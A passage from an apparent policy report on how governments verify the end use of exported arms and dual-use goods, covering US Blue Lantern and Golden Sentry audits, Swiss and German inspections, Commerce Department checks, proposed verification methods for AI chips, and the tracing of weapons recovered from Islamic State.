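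An unfavorable result also doesn't necessarily mean that goods were diverted. A company can get an unfavorable result for ignoring the embassy's letter or for having a poor lock on its warehouse. When the check comes before the license, the goods haven't left the United States, so they can't have been diverted abroad.

The category closest to a count of diversions is unauthorized re-exports and re-transfers. The law firm's summaries report 18 of these among 1,185 closed cases, or about 1.5%, in the five years between 2019 and 2024 that the table covers. Yet the summaries for 2019, 2021 and 2022 also report that State found no indications of potential or actual diversion, so it evidently doesn't count every unauthorized re-transfer as a diversion. Neither the 18 cases nor the reported absence of diversion shows how often American weapons reach unauthorized recipients.

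### Screening buyers and checking use

Blue Lantern is best at catching bad buyers and intermediaries before anything ships. FAS describes a 2004 check on a request to export pistols to Central America. The supposed end user turned out to be a front company that a gun retailer had set up while under investigation for breaking local firearms laws. State denied the license. An official in Washington who had only the application might well have approved it, and a visit after delivery would have come too late to keep the pistols from the retailer.

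The program has also found problems in friendly countries. Of 191 unfavorable results from fiscal years 2002 through 2004 that FAS obtained with a freedom of information request, 26 involved NATO members. State reported that about a quarter of its 50 unfavorable checks in 2002 involved possible transshipment through allied countries, mostly of aircraft spare parts.

If a buyer refuses to cooperate before State issues a license, State can withhold the license until the buyer answers. After delivery, a refusal means State does not know where the goods are or what the buyer is doing with them.

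It is unclear how many checks take place after delivery, because the law firm's summaries don't divide the annual totals by stage. For firearms, GAO's figures show that most of the 376 checks from 2017 through 2019 included a check before the license, either alone or together with one after shipment, so fewer than half took place only after shipment.

Checks after shipment are supposed to cover use as well as receipt. But according to GAO, State's guidebook recommends site visits to learn about a company's operations, ownership, organization, reliability, security and inventory procedures. Such visits help assess a dealer or repair shop and can expose a missing item, but like any custody check, they reveal little about how the arms are used.

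The law firm's lists of causes for unfavorable findings between 2019 and 2025 do not include use for a forbidden purpose. The broad category of "derogatory information" could include some misuse, and the lists for some years give only the leading causes. But neither the summaries nor GAO's audits describe a case from these years in which a Blue Lantern visit established that an authorized buyer had misused a weapon.

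State's secrecy makes this harder to judge. The department had GAO remove from the public audit any indication of whether the 85 referred cases might involve violations, how many went on to law enforcement, and whether the checks focused on hardware or services. In older records, FAS found three unfavorable results from 2003 involving Pakistan and F-16 spare parts, but couldn't tell whether State had stopped an illegal export in advance or confirmed that Pakistan's government had broken its promises.

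Embassy staff also need to be able to reach the buyer. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, State suspended routine checks there and consulted the Ukrainian embassy in Washington to verify transactions. Checks inside the country resumed in fiscal 2023, with a limited number of site visits where security allowed.

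## Golden Sentry checks on weapons supplied by the US government

After Congress amended the Arms Export Control Act in 1996 to require end-use monitoring, the Defense Department created Golden Sentry to monitor weapons that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments. The program covers most of what the department transfers, but most of those items get only occasional checks.

The buyer agrees to monitoring in advance. Its contract with the US government, called a letter of offer and acceptance, contains the promises that the act requires about the purpose, transfer and security of the items. The buyer also agrees to let American officials observe the items and to provide information about how it uses them.

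### Routine and enhanced checks

The inspectors work in security cooperation organizations, which are Defense Department offices inside US embassies that also manage arms transfers and deal with the host country's forces. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) writes their rules and runs the database in which they record results. There are two levels of monitoring:

| | Routine | Enhanced |
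|---|---|---|
| Items | Everything not on the enhanced list, from helmets to tanks | Listed sensitive items, such as Javelin, Stinger and Tomahawk missiles and portable night vision devices |
| Frequency | At least one check per country each quarter, of any item or group of items | Every item within 90 days of arrival, then once a year |
| Method | Observation, usually during other work | Inventory by serial number, and inspection of the storage site against a checklist |

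A routine check can be minimal. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022), an audit of monitoring in El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, describes one that consisted of looking at a social media post showing an American-supplied airplane being loaded with COVID-19 vaccines. For another, embassy staff watched five helicopters fly during an Independence Day celebration. Still, casual observation sometimes reveals a possible violation. GAO's 2025 audit of arms transfers reports that an official noticed markings on American-supplied vehicles suggesting that the recipient had moved them to an unauthorized unit.

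Enhanced checks are much closer to an audit. One official told GAO that he always examines the seals on missile containers and checks the missile for tampering if a seal is broken. Another official found during an inventory that some night vision devices were missing.

The US embassy offices in El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras had inaccurate lists of the items they needed to inventory. Staff in El Salvador left out 268 of 303 sensitive items because they wrongly believed that these did not need enhanced checks. Nobody was responsible for verifying the lists, so the errors lasted for years. The offices in Guatemala and Honduras also missed routine checks, and each carried them out every quarter in only one of the five fiscal years from 2017 to 2021.

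The problem extended to South America. The Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2025) found that embassy staff in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Paraguay and Uruguay did not consistently carry out or document the required inventories, storage inspections and routine checks in fiscal years 2018 through 2022. The auditors blamed weak supervision and unclear rules. They wanted DSCA to explain how inspectors should verify each requirement on the storage checklists, which suggests that two inspectors could have looked at the same depot and reached different conclusions.

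### Custody, not use

Better lists and checklists would help Golden Sentry verify custody of equipment, but not how recipients use it. Defense Department officials told GAO in 2022 that they had not designed the program to verify use. Its visits establish whether the recipient still has the items and is protecting them as required.

This is hard to reconcile with the department's guidance, which describes the program as verifying that recipients use American weapons in accordance with their agreements. It also leaves a gap in the assurance about use that the Arms Export Control Act requires.

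In its written reply to GAO, the department said its staff were unlikely to see misuse because their visits "do not include observation of the recipient's operational use". It expected to hear of misuse from third parties. It also relied on the buyer's assurances and on the buyer's interest in future American arms. It added that most problems came from honest misunderstandings about when a buyer needed US approval.

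Relying on reports from third parties only works if someone follows them up, and GAO found cases where nobody had. In 2018 the *Miami Herald* reported that Honduran military police had used American-made rifles to injure and kill civilians, but neither the State Department nor the Defense Department investigated. State Department officials could not tell whether the rifles came from a commercial sale or a Defense Department program, and the Defense Department did not answer GAO's questions about the rifles. State also publishes annual reports on human rights in each country, including abuses by security forces, but its officials said they had not considered using these to look for misuse of American equipment.

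### The Guatemalan jeeps

Between 2013 and 2018, the United States gave Guatemala 220 jeeps for task forces of police, soldiers and customs officials meant to fight drug trafficking, mainly in border areas. On August 31, 2018, President Jimmy Morales announced that he would not renew the mandate of CICIG, a UN-backed anti-corruption commission that was reportedly investigating his campaign finances. That day, seven of the jeeps, with weapons mounted on them, circled the US embassy in Guatemala City. Observers later saw them parked in front of CICIG's headquarters.

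The US government regarded this as intimidation. A Guatemalan official denied any connection with CICIG and said the jeeps had gone out to "protect different justice and security entities". The jeeps were supposed to be in Zacapa, in eastern Guatemala, for operations against drug traffickers or terrorists.

The jeeps did not fall under Golden Sentry. The Defense Department had supplied them under a separate counter-narcotics law, which its officials said did not require end-use monitoring. The case is therefore not an example of a failed Golden Sentry inspection, but it does show why one would have been of little help, since it would have found the jeeps still with the task force. When GAO asked whether the department would have responded differently if Golden Sentry had covered the jeeps, officials said it would not have.

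More allegations followed. A press photograph from October 2018 appeared to show one of the jeeps patrolling a university campus whose students had protested against Morales. State asked Guatemala about two further patrols in the capital in January 2019. In October 2021, press and social media reports placed jeeps at protests against a mining company in El Estor, but the Defense Department could not establish where or when the photographs were taken.

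The two departments initially recorded only one of these five allegations in their tracking documents, and neither opened a formal investigation. State said the jeeps were not its responsibility because they were outside Golden Sentry, while the Defense Department said that investigating was State's job.

In February 2019, after a policy review found repeated misuse, the Defense Department stopped giving the task forces equipment and training as a penalty. It also held back 38 more jeeps, worth almost $3 million, which were already in Guatemala and were still in storage in September 2022. But the department had no authority to take back the jeeps that the task force had misused. In May 2022 it asked Guatemala to reassign those jeeps to the army. Guatemala agreed, but had not done so by mid-July.

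### What happens to reported incidents

The State Department decides whether an incident breaches a transfer agreement and whether to tell Congress, but it relies mainly on the Defense Department to find incidents. DSCA keeps a tracker of potential violations. GAO found that the tracker contained 158 incidents by February 2025, most of them reported between 2019 and 2024. Of the 158, 53 were still open, and State had received 23 of those more than three years earlier.

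Embassy monitoring is the main source of reports, but 12 incidents came to light through news or social media, 15 through reports by the recipients, and two through intelligence channels. GAO also identified three incidents that had been reported directly to State and never appeared in the tracker.

State may close a case without reaching a conclusion. The tracker listed no findings for 43 of the 105 closed incidents, and the entries for another 30 did not make clear what State had found. In one case, an adversary had reportedly obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile whose serial number was in the tracker. The case closed in 2024, but the State official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated it. In a case that was still open, another official did not remember a 2020 report that a terrorist organization had acquired an American military vehicle.

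The State Department has reported three violations to Congress since 2019. One was a security violation, which it reported in an informal briefing. The other two were transfer violations in a single country, where a hostile armed group was operating American-supplied vehicles. None of the three involved using equipment for an unauthorized purpose, and the department judged all of them to be less than substantial.

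The law requires the State Department to report to Congress promptly when it receives information that a substantial violation may have occurred, but officials said they usually consider reporting only after confirming a violation. Since many investigations have no deadline and leave no written findings, this practice can keep a serious allegation from Congress indefinitely.

GAO examined 12 incidents in detail, each involving a different country. While these were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 countries. GAO picked the incidents to show a variety of problems, so they are not a representative sample, and an allegation is not proof of a breach. But a buyer loses its eligibility only after a formal finding of a substantial violation, so it stays eligible under that rule if an investigation never finishes.

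In one of the 12 cases, DSCA reported that a country might be using an American-supplied aircraft for unauthorized purposes. State did look into the report, but concluded that there was no violation because the letter of offer and acceptance had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. It told the embassy to get the requirements clarified.

The State Department can act when it reaches a firm finding. In one case outside the group of 12, it confirmed a transfer violation, paused security assistance to the country, and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there.

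### Why officials hesitate to report

The Defense Department's manual requires embassy staff to report every potential violation immediately. In practice, staff use their judgment, partly because the State Department has never defined which incidents it wants reported. State officials disagreed when GAO asked them. One wanted to know of any failure to meet the security rules for sensitive weapons, while another thought embassy staff could deal with something like a hole in a fence themselves.

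Staff in four countries said that if they found a problem such as the wrong lock on a storeroom, they might first work with the host country to fix it. This is sensible for a lock and probably gets it replaced sooner, but the same approach is riskier for more serious problems. A Defense Department official said that embassy staff might not tell State about poorly secured night vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the host country. The inspectors also have to work with the recipient's officers every week, including on future transfers.

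Some officials also wanted to establish the facts before reporting. In one case, this delayed notice to the State Department by more than a year. State learned of 17 incidents more than a month after DSCA did.

The State Department office that handles these cases told GAO that it had competing responsibilities. It kept no official records of most decisions, and its officials searched old emails to answer GAO's questions. As of September 2025, State's manual did not make any office responsible for investigating violations. State accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, which included setting deadlines, documenting findings and defining what embassies should report.

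### Ukraine: counting weapons in a war

Enhanced monitoring depends on inspectors being able to visit a depot once a year and find the weapons there. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made this impossible for much of the American equipment. The United States evacuated most of its embassy staff from Kyiv that month, and its European military command suspended enhanced checks in Ukraine. Some checks resumed in safer areas in about May, but American staff still could not go near the front.

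In December 2022, DSCA changed its rules to let recipients in a hostile environment do their own inventories and report the results. According to GAO's *Ukraine* (2024), Ukrainian officials confirmed the status of weapons by video call, email and text message, and used barcode scanners to send in serial numbers. The scanners were at supply depots rather than on the front line, where Ukrainian troops were firing missiles.

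DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that the share of sensitive items in Ukraine that were overdue for an inventory fell from 87% in February 2023 to 56% in July. In June, the overdue items were worth about $1 billion, out of a total of $1.7 billion for all sensitive items. An overdue item isn't necessarily missing, since it may be in a depot that nobody has visited or may have been used in combat.

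The inspector general gave several reasons for the remaining gap:

- Until December 2022 there were no procedures for enhanced monitoring in a war.
- The embassy's monitoring office had few people. In March 2023 it had one American employee and three local staff to cover transfer hubs in a neighboring country.
- Weapons often went to the front within days of arriving in Ukraine, and Ukrainian forces were slow to report what they had fired or lost.
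- Allies passed on American weapons without the monitors always hearing about it.
- DSCA was slow to update its database. Some launcher grips for Stinger missiles did not appear in it until 7 to 15 months after delivery.

Ukrainian forces did much of the counting themselves. In a sample of 174 items that DSCA had added to the database between October 2022 and early February 2023, American staff had inventoried about 36% and Ukrainian forces 42%. Nobody had inventoried the other 22%. The improvement therefore depends partly on trusting Ukraine's reports. Defense Department officials told GAO that Ukraine had been open with them, and said in October 2023 that they had no credible evidence of diversion of advanced American weapons. The inspector general's evaluation did not examine diversion, and by January 2024 the department had not formally assessed whether the new methods worked.

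Golden Sentry's handling of allegations was not very reassuring either. Officials in Poland knew of claims that someone had improperly transferred American weapons, but considered them consistent with Russian disinformation, and DSCA never received them. The claims may well have been false, but if officials discard allegations without recording them, nobody can later check their judgment.

Enhanced checks cover only a small part of the aid. GAO reported that routine items made up 91% of what the United States had approved for Ukraine from its own military stocks, and that the Defense Department generally did not track whether these items had been lost or destroyed.

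The Intercept (2025) reports that later reviews found marked improvement in Ukraine as the United States added staff and expanded enhanced monitoring. It also notes that Ukraine had strong incentives to cooperate. A buyer less dependent on further shipments might not have reported serial numbers as readily.

### Israel: coverage falls

Monitoring in Israel deteriorated during the war that followed the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023. The DoD inspector general published its *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* in December 2025, with parts blacked out, including the types of weapons involved.

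Before the war, 69% of the sensitive items available for inspection had up-to-date reviews. By November 2024 the share had fallen to 44%, and the rest were more than 30 days overdue, according to the Dayton Daily News. Noury (2025), in Defense News, describes the same percentages as the share of items for which the Pentagon maintained records. On either account, American officials did not know the current status of many weapons they were supposed to check every year.

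The auditors attributed the decline to staff shortages and the conflict. The Jerusalem Post adds that State Department travel restrictions prevented the embassy's monitors from doing some of their work, and that Israeli forces had already deployed much of the equipment. The monitors continued to record Israeli notices of weapons fired in combat, but many database entries did not show whether an item was in storage, in the field or gone. The auditors also criticized DSCA and US Central Command, the military headquarters for the region, for failing to inspect the monitoring office, when an inspection might have revealed the problem earlier. Both have since agreed to carry out in-person or remote reviews in 2026.

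At the last counts in these audits, the up-to-date share was 44% in both countries. In Ukraine it had risen from 13% in five months, while in Israel it had fallen from 69%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Israeli one leaves out items unavailable for inspection. Still, the contrast suggests that war alone does not determine how well monitoring works. Ukraine's figures improved after DSCA wrote new procedures and Ukrainian forces began doing much of the counting.

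The Jerusalem Post notes that incomplete monitoring does not imply that Israel misused the weapons. Even complete monitoring would not have ruled out misuse, because it checks custody of the weapons, and the legal disputes over Israel's conduct concern how it used them.

### The 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14383, of February 2026, orders new criteria for deciding which weapons need enhanced monitoring. In May 2023 the inspector general had recommended that DSCA and other agencies review and update the existing list of these weapons, but they had not done so by that November.

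The effect of new criteria depends on whether they lengthen or shorten the list. A shorter list would let a small embassy office keep up with its annual inventories and concentrate on the technology that an adversary would most like to examine. It would also raise the share of items with current inventories, even if nobody inspected any more weapons. Items removed from the list would get only routine checks, so an inspector might never see a particular missile again. A longer list would make inventories harder to keep up with, and offices in several countries have already struggled to count what is on the current one.

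The audits have led to other changes. By June 2026, the Defense Department had carried out two of the five recommendations in GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022). Regional commands must now review the monitoring data at least quarterly. Under an updated handbook, the department will work with State to decide who investigates alleged misuse of equipment that Golden Sentry doesn't cover, such as the Guatemalan jeeps.

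In the recommendation that bears most directly on use, GAO asked the Defense Department to evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance that recipients use American equipment only for its intended purpose. The department agreed in 2022, but the recommendation is still open. In December 2025, department officials said they were working with the State Department on a study.

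## Inspections after delivery, from small arms to AI chips

Few governments besides the United States send anyone abroad to inspect weapons they have sold. Sweden sometimes wrote a right of inspection into its certificates, but Bromley found that it never used the right systematically, largely for lack of staff and money. Britain concentrated on assessing risk before export. In the 2010s, Switzerland and Germany took up post-shipment verification, in which the exporting state inspects weapons on site after delivery. The US Commerce Department does the same for dual-use goods, and researchers have proposed versions for AI chips.

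### Swiss grenades in Syria

On July 1, 2012, a Swiss newspaper published a photograph of a Swiss hand grenade, apparently in Syria. The grenade came from a 2003 shipment by the manufacturer RUAG to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to *Federal Council acknowledges inquiries concerning Swiss hand grenades allegedly used in Syria* (2012), a statement from SECO, the office that licenses Swiss arms exports. This was the order mentioned earlier, of more than 225,000 grenades sold under a loosely worded ban on re-export. All of them were for the UAE's armed forces, according to The Local's *Swiss grenades found in Syria* (2012).

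Switzerland suspended new licenses for the UAE, and the two countries set up a joint commission to investigate. The Swiss Federal Council's *Swiss hand grenades in Syria* (2012) reported the outcome that September. In 2004 the UAE had given some of the grenades to Jordan, saying it wanted to support Jordan's fight against terrorism, and from there they had evidently reached Syria. The gift to Jordan came to light only eight years later, through a press photograph.

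The UAE assured Switzerland in writing that it had re-exported no other Swiss weapons, and Switzerland resumed licensing on the day it announced the findings. For any new purchase, however, the UAE had to accept on-site inspections, and a senior official had to sign the promise. Swiss forms had explicitly ruled out gifts and loans since 2006, which was too late to cover these grenades. The government now decided to add that wording to its arms export ordinance.

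Since November 2012, Switzerland has been able to reserve a right of inspection when it licenses an arms export. SECO's *Exportations de matériel de guerre en 2024* (2025) counts 65 inspections in 40 countries since then, or about five a year. In 2024, inspectors went to Bangladesh, Croatia, Cyprus, India, Malta and Serbia. Switzerland approved 1,914 export applications that year. Even if inspectors had checked goods from ten licenses in each country, they would have covered 60 licenses, equal to about 3% of the number approved that year.

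The share is even smaller by value, since the six countries together received less than 0.6% of Swiss arms exports in 2024. India received none that year, so the inspectors there must have been checking older deliveries. Germany, the largest customer, took about 31%. Skipping Germany to visit buyers that seem riskier is reasonable, but inspectors will probably never check most Swiss exports.

During one visit, in February 2025, Jordan refused to let Swiss inspectors see certain weapons, and there was "no trace" of some others, according to Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors*. The missing weapons may have been lost, used up or passed on. The public learned of the visit only because the broadcaster SRF obtained SECO's report under transparency rules.

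Such visits may become rarer. On November 29, 2026, Swiss voters approved looser export rules with 54.3% of the vote. Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026) reports that buyers will no longer need Swiss consent for every re-transfer, although the government can still demand a promise not to re-export when foreign policy, neutrality or security requires it. That promise includes the right of inspection, so, as Swissinfo notes, a buyer who doesn't have to make it doesn't have to admit inspectors. President Guy Parmelin defended the change partly by arguing that the Swiss arms industry can't survive on domestic orders and has to stay in its partners' supply chains.

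### German checks on small arms

Germany introduced post-shipment controls in 2015 and has carried out visits since 2017. Bundesregierung (2026), the German government's report on its 2025 arms exports, describes the procedure. The controls apply to small arms, light weapons, and certain other firearms, such as pistols and sniper rifles, that go to state buyers outside the EU, NATO and a few countries that Germany treats like NATO members. The buyer must agree to a later inspection before Germany grants the license. After delivery, inspectors check whether the named recipient still holds the weapons.

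The buyer also promises not to pass the weapons to another user within its country without German consent. Such a clause would have been useful in the case of the Heckler & Koch rifles, which reached the barred Mexican states without leaving Mexico. Under the "new for old" rule, a state buyer must destroy the weapons that the new ones replace. If it is enlarging its arsenal instead, it must promise to destroy the new weapons when it retires them.

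If inspectors find a breach or the buyer refuses an agreed visit, German policy is to stop further arms deliveries until the buyer puts things right. A refusal like Jordan's would therefore have the same consequence as a missing rifle, and German officials wouldn't have to prove what happened to weapons they weren't allowed to see.

The government says it has made many visits since 2017, and lists Brazil, India, Indonesia and Singapore for 2025. But the scheme leaves out nearly all the arms Germany sells. In 2025, licenses for small arms and light weapons to countries outside the favored group were worth about €21 million, less than 0.2% of the €13.3 billion for all arms. Including the pistols and sniper rifles would raise this share a little. The scheme excludes tanks, warships and aircraft, although small arms are easier to divert and arguably deserve attention first.

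### Commerce Department checks on dual-use goods

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspects dual-use exports on a larger scale. It completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. Of these, 54 took place before BIS had decided on a license, and the other 1,786, or 97%, were post-shipment verifications. The State Department's Blue Lantern program, by contrast, does much of its work before anything ships.

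Export control officers, whom BIS stations at American embassies and consulates, carried out about 88% of the checks. BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement in fiscal 2026 and began hiring agents and additional overseas officers, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, so it made roughly six checks for every hundred applications. The share of exports it inspects is somewhat different, because one license can cover many shipments and some dual-use goods need no license. The annual report doesn't give the number of checks that found a problem, so there is no equivalent of Blue Lantern's unfavorable rate.

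When BIS can't confirm that a foreign company is genuine and reliable, it can put the company on its Unverified List. American exporters then can't ship to that company under license exceptions, which are standing permissions to export certain controlled goods without an individual license. Even for goods that need no license, the exporter must first get a signed promise from the company to follow US export rules and cooperate with checks. A company comes off the list when BIS verifies it. The Entity List is much harsher, because exporters need a license to ship to a listed company and BIS often refuses it.

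A company may want to cooperate and still fail a check because its government won't let the inspectors in. Before October 2022, BIS usually responded by putting the company on the Unverified List, which a government might be willing to tolerate. That month, BIS made a host government's sustained refusal to cooperate a ground for putting the company on the Entity List. Under the accompanying policy, BIS starts the process of adding a company to the Unverified List if the government has blocked a check for 60 days, and starts moving it to the Entity List after another 60.

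China was the main target. American officers there need the commerce ministry to arrange their visits, and the ministry had been delaying the visits. BIS put 31 Chinese organizations on the Unverified List on the day it announced the new rule. By December 2022 the ministry had let enough checks go ahead for BIS to remove about 25 Chinese organizations from the list. Russia did not cooperate, and BIS moved nine Russian organizations to the Entity List.

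The rule seems to have worked in China because Chinese companies wanted American goods and their government could restore access without giving up much. Russia was already under sweeping export controls, so the threat mattered less there. Even with cooperation, a visit that the host ministry arranges gives the company time to prepare, and officers who find a machine tool in the right factory still don't know what it made the week before. BIS's annual report doesn't show how many of the 1,840 checks took place in China, so it isn't clear from the report whether the cooperation has lasted.

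### Where a chip is, who has it and what it does

Advanced AI chips are also dual-use goods under BIS's control. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that US chip controls assume someone can verify the user and the use after the sale, although the controls themselves provide no means of doing so. Avellar and Grunewald examined ten methods that they think the United States could put in place within about a year:

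| What it checks | Method | Readiness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Tracing export documents | Partly established | Low |
| Location | On-site inspection | Established | High |
| Location | Remote video inspection with fixed cameras | Partly established | Medium |
| Location | Video walkthrough that an auditor directs | Partly established | Medium |
| Location | Recalling randomly chosen chips | New | High |
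| Location | Timing a chip's replies to a server | New | High |
| End user | Stricter customer checks by exporters | Established | Medium |
| End user | Audits of those customer checks | Partly established | Medium |
| End use | Comparing declared use with line of business | Partly established | Low |
| End use | Auditing how much computing a cloud customer gets | New | Medium |

**Location** is the easiest to check because it is a physical fact. In the timing method, a trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip answers using a secret key that proves its identity. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 400 kilometers away by fiber. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be slow.

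Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method can't locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, and a capable evader might distort the timing. The method is probably most useful for deciding where to send an inspector.

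In a random recall, BIS would pick serial numbers and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Suppose a data center has secretly sold 10% of its chips. If BIS asks for 20 at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. BIS would first need a central register of who owns which chips and embassy staff who can recognize a fake.

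On-site inspection needs good records too. BIS knows how many chips exporters have shipped to a customer, but in most cases it doesn't require the customer to keep a current inventory of the chips on site. Even with good records, inspectors can be fooled. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The indictment alleges that non-working replicas stood in for servers that had already gone. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors read the equipment's serial numbers and also test whether it works.

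To verify the **end user**, exporters collect ownership records and check owners and directors against government lists. These checks can catch a front company before the sale, but they don't monitor the buyer afterwards. They also depend on the exporter wanting to know who the buyer is. In 2025 the software company Cadence Design Systems admitted exporting chip-design tools without a license. BIS said that Cadence had reason to know that its customer was an alias of a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Cadence faced $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures, according to Miller & Chevalier. Such penalties give other exporters a reason to check their customers more carefully, and BIS can collect them much more easily from an American company than from a Chinese university.

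**End use** is the hardest to check because the same chip in the same building can do permitted work one day and forbidden work the next. The simplest method is to ask customers how they plan to use the chips and compare their answers with the business they are in. This would catch a small biology laboratory that orders an enormous amount of computing, but it would miss a front company with a plausible business.

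An audit of computing capacity gives firmer numbers. A cloud provider can estimate the work that a customer's chips have done by multiplying four quantities:

total operations = peak operations per second × share of peak used × seconds active × number of chips

For example, if a customer runs 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% of peak for 30 days, the total is about 10²⁴ operations. That total would show whether the customer had exceeded a limit on computing, but not whether the customer was designing medicines or analyzing intercepted messages for an army.

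More detailed monitoring narrows down how chips might be used but doesn't identify the purpose. Ansari describes software that distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who are trying to disguise their work, and detecting training doesn't show what the AI is for. Meters built into the chips would be harder to tamper with, but they would still mostly count operations, and they need an estimated 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely.

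The amount of computing a customer uses isn't always a good guide to danger. Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not take an exceptional amount. A limit high enough to avoid affecting ordinary customers could miss those uses.

### Chip rules in 2026

As of mid-2026, the United States had no general requirement that exported AI chips report their location. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to impose one on advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Some approved foreign data centers already had to keep inventories and report to BIS twice a year, in return for receiving chips without individual licenses.

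Exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. In January 2026, the government began reviewing applications for some of these chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, if exporters met security, testing and production criteria. It had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan for worldwide chip licensing, in May 2025, but a year later it still had not formally repealed it.

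Cloud computing complicates inspections because a company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in a data center abroad, and the chip never leaves its licensed location. In July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate such rentals, though the Remote Access Security Act, then before Congress, would let BIS do so. BIS had already warned Americans that they might need a license to help train AI models for companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo if they knew the work would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That rule concerns end use, and whether it applies depends on what the American supplier knows.

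### A lender that asked about use

The Export-Import Bank of the United States, a government lender that supports American exports, has monitored end use by requiring buyers to report on it. Since 1994 it has been able to finance dual-use exports if they are nonlethal and mainly for civilian purposes. According to GAO's *Export-Import Bank* (2026), the buyer certifies each year that the use is still primarily civilian, and describes both the civilian and the military uses. A bank engineer follows up on late reports and decides, within 120 days of the start of the year, whether the information shows that the buyer complied in the previous year.

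This question is more directly about use than the ones a weapons inspector usually asks, but the buyer provides the answer. GAO did not verify what buyers told the bank or assess whether the method worked. In 2017, GAO had found that the bank sometimes made its decision before the documents arrived or after the bank's own deadline.

The bank's last case was a pair of satellites for the Mexican government, which the bank had agreed to finance in 2012. Mexico had to supply documents through 2024. According to GAO's *Export-Import Bank* (2025), Mexico's duty to report ended when it made the final repayment in January 2025. By August 2026 the bank was not monitoring any dual-use exports, because borrowers had repaid every such loan and it had approved no new ones since fiscal 2012. The satellites could still be used for military purposes after the loan was repaid, but the bank no longer had a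 contract that obliged Mexico to report such use.

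## Tracing weapons recovered in war zones

Inspectors from an exporting state see only what the buyer shows them, whereas field tracing starts with weapons that have already left the buyer's hands. Investigators examine arms that soldiers or police have captured, seized or picked up as wreckage, and use sales records to trace them back to the last lawful owner. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), which compiled the sample of 75 end-use documents, has done this in countries including Iraq, Syria and Ukraine.

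### From a serial number to the last lawful owner

The investigators first need access to the weapon, which usually comes from the force that recovered it. They photograph it, record its GPS location, interview the people holding it, and then copy its marks. A serial number identifies a single item, while a lot number identifies a production batch that may contain thousands of rockets or cartridges. Some marks are inside the weapon, so pictures on social media are rarely enough.

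CAR traces only some of what it documents, to avoid swamping governments and companies with requests. For each item it traces, it asks the maker or the maker's government who bought the item, when, and with what paperwork. CAR then asks that buyer where the item went next, and repeats the question with each later owner until one has no further record or doesn't answer. If that owner had promised to keep the item, CAR has probably found where the diversion began.

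Investigators can fill gaps in the records by comparing recovered weapons. Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) describes a cache south of Mosul that held 122 Chinese light machine guns with serial numbers in or close to sequence. Weapons with neighboring numbers probably left the factory together, so the organization concluded that someone had diverted a large batch from a single buyer.

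Many traces fail, often because lot numbers are missing or old records have been lost. Almost 93% of the ammunition in the study was small-caliber, and loose cartridges rarely carry lot numbers, which are usually on the box. Belgium linked a rifle found in the Syrian city of Kobane to a 1979 order for Pakistan, but it had accidentally destroyed its export records for those years. Pakistan confirmed that it had received the rifle but couldn't say where it went next.

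Several owners may also hold items from the same lot. Yugoslavia's forces received more than 200,000 M79 rockets before the country broke up, and its successor states inherited them. When CAR asked about M79 rockets found in Iraq and Syria, Slovenia replied that it had sent rockets from eight of the lots to Slovakia for destruction in 2005. Slovakia confirmed that a company there had destroyed them, so somebody else evidently had rockets from the same lots.

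Some suppliers remove the identifying marks. Chinese rifles captured at Kobane had their serial numbers milled off and the metal painted black. Investigators had seen the same alterations on hundreds of rifles that Sudan's intelligence service gave to armed groups in South Sudan. The match suggested a possible link to Sudan, but CAR could not establish who had sent the rifles to Syria.

### Islamic State's weapons

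From July 2014 to November 2017, CAR's teams worked along the front lines of Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. They documented 1,832 weapons and 40,984 units of ammunition during 84 site visits in Iraq and 27 in Syria.

China and Russia made more than half of these items. Eastern European members of the EU made more than 30% of the weapons and 20% of the ammunition. The United States made only 2% of the weapons. However, CAR may have undercounted American-type rifles, because the soldiers who recovered these prized weapons may have passed them on before investigators arrived.

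Weapons are often lost or diverted by a country other than the one that made them. At least 12% of the weapons had come from Iraqi government stocks, much of which Islamic State captured in 2014. CAR traced many newer rockets and missiles to purchases in Eastern Europe by the United States and Saudi Arabia, which were both supporting rebels in Syria.

The fastest diversion involved a guided anti-tank missile made in Bulgaria. Bulgaria exported it to the US Army on December 12, 2015, through Kiesler Police Supply, a dealer in Indiana. Iraqi police had recovered its launch tube from Islamic State in Ramadi by February 9, 2016, at most 59 days later.

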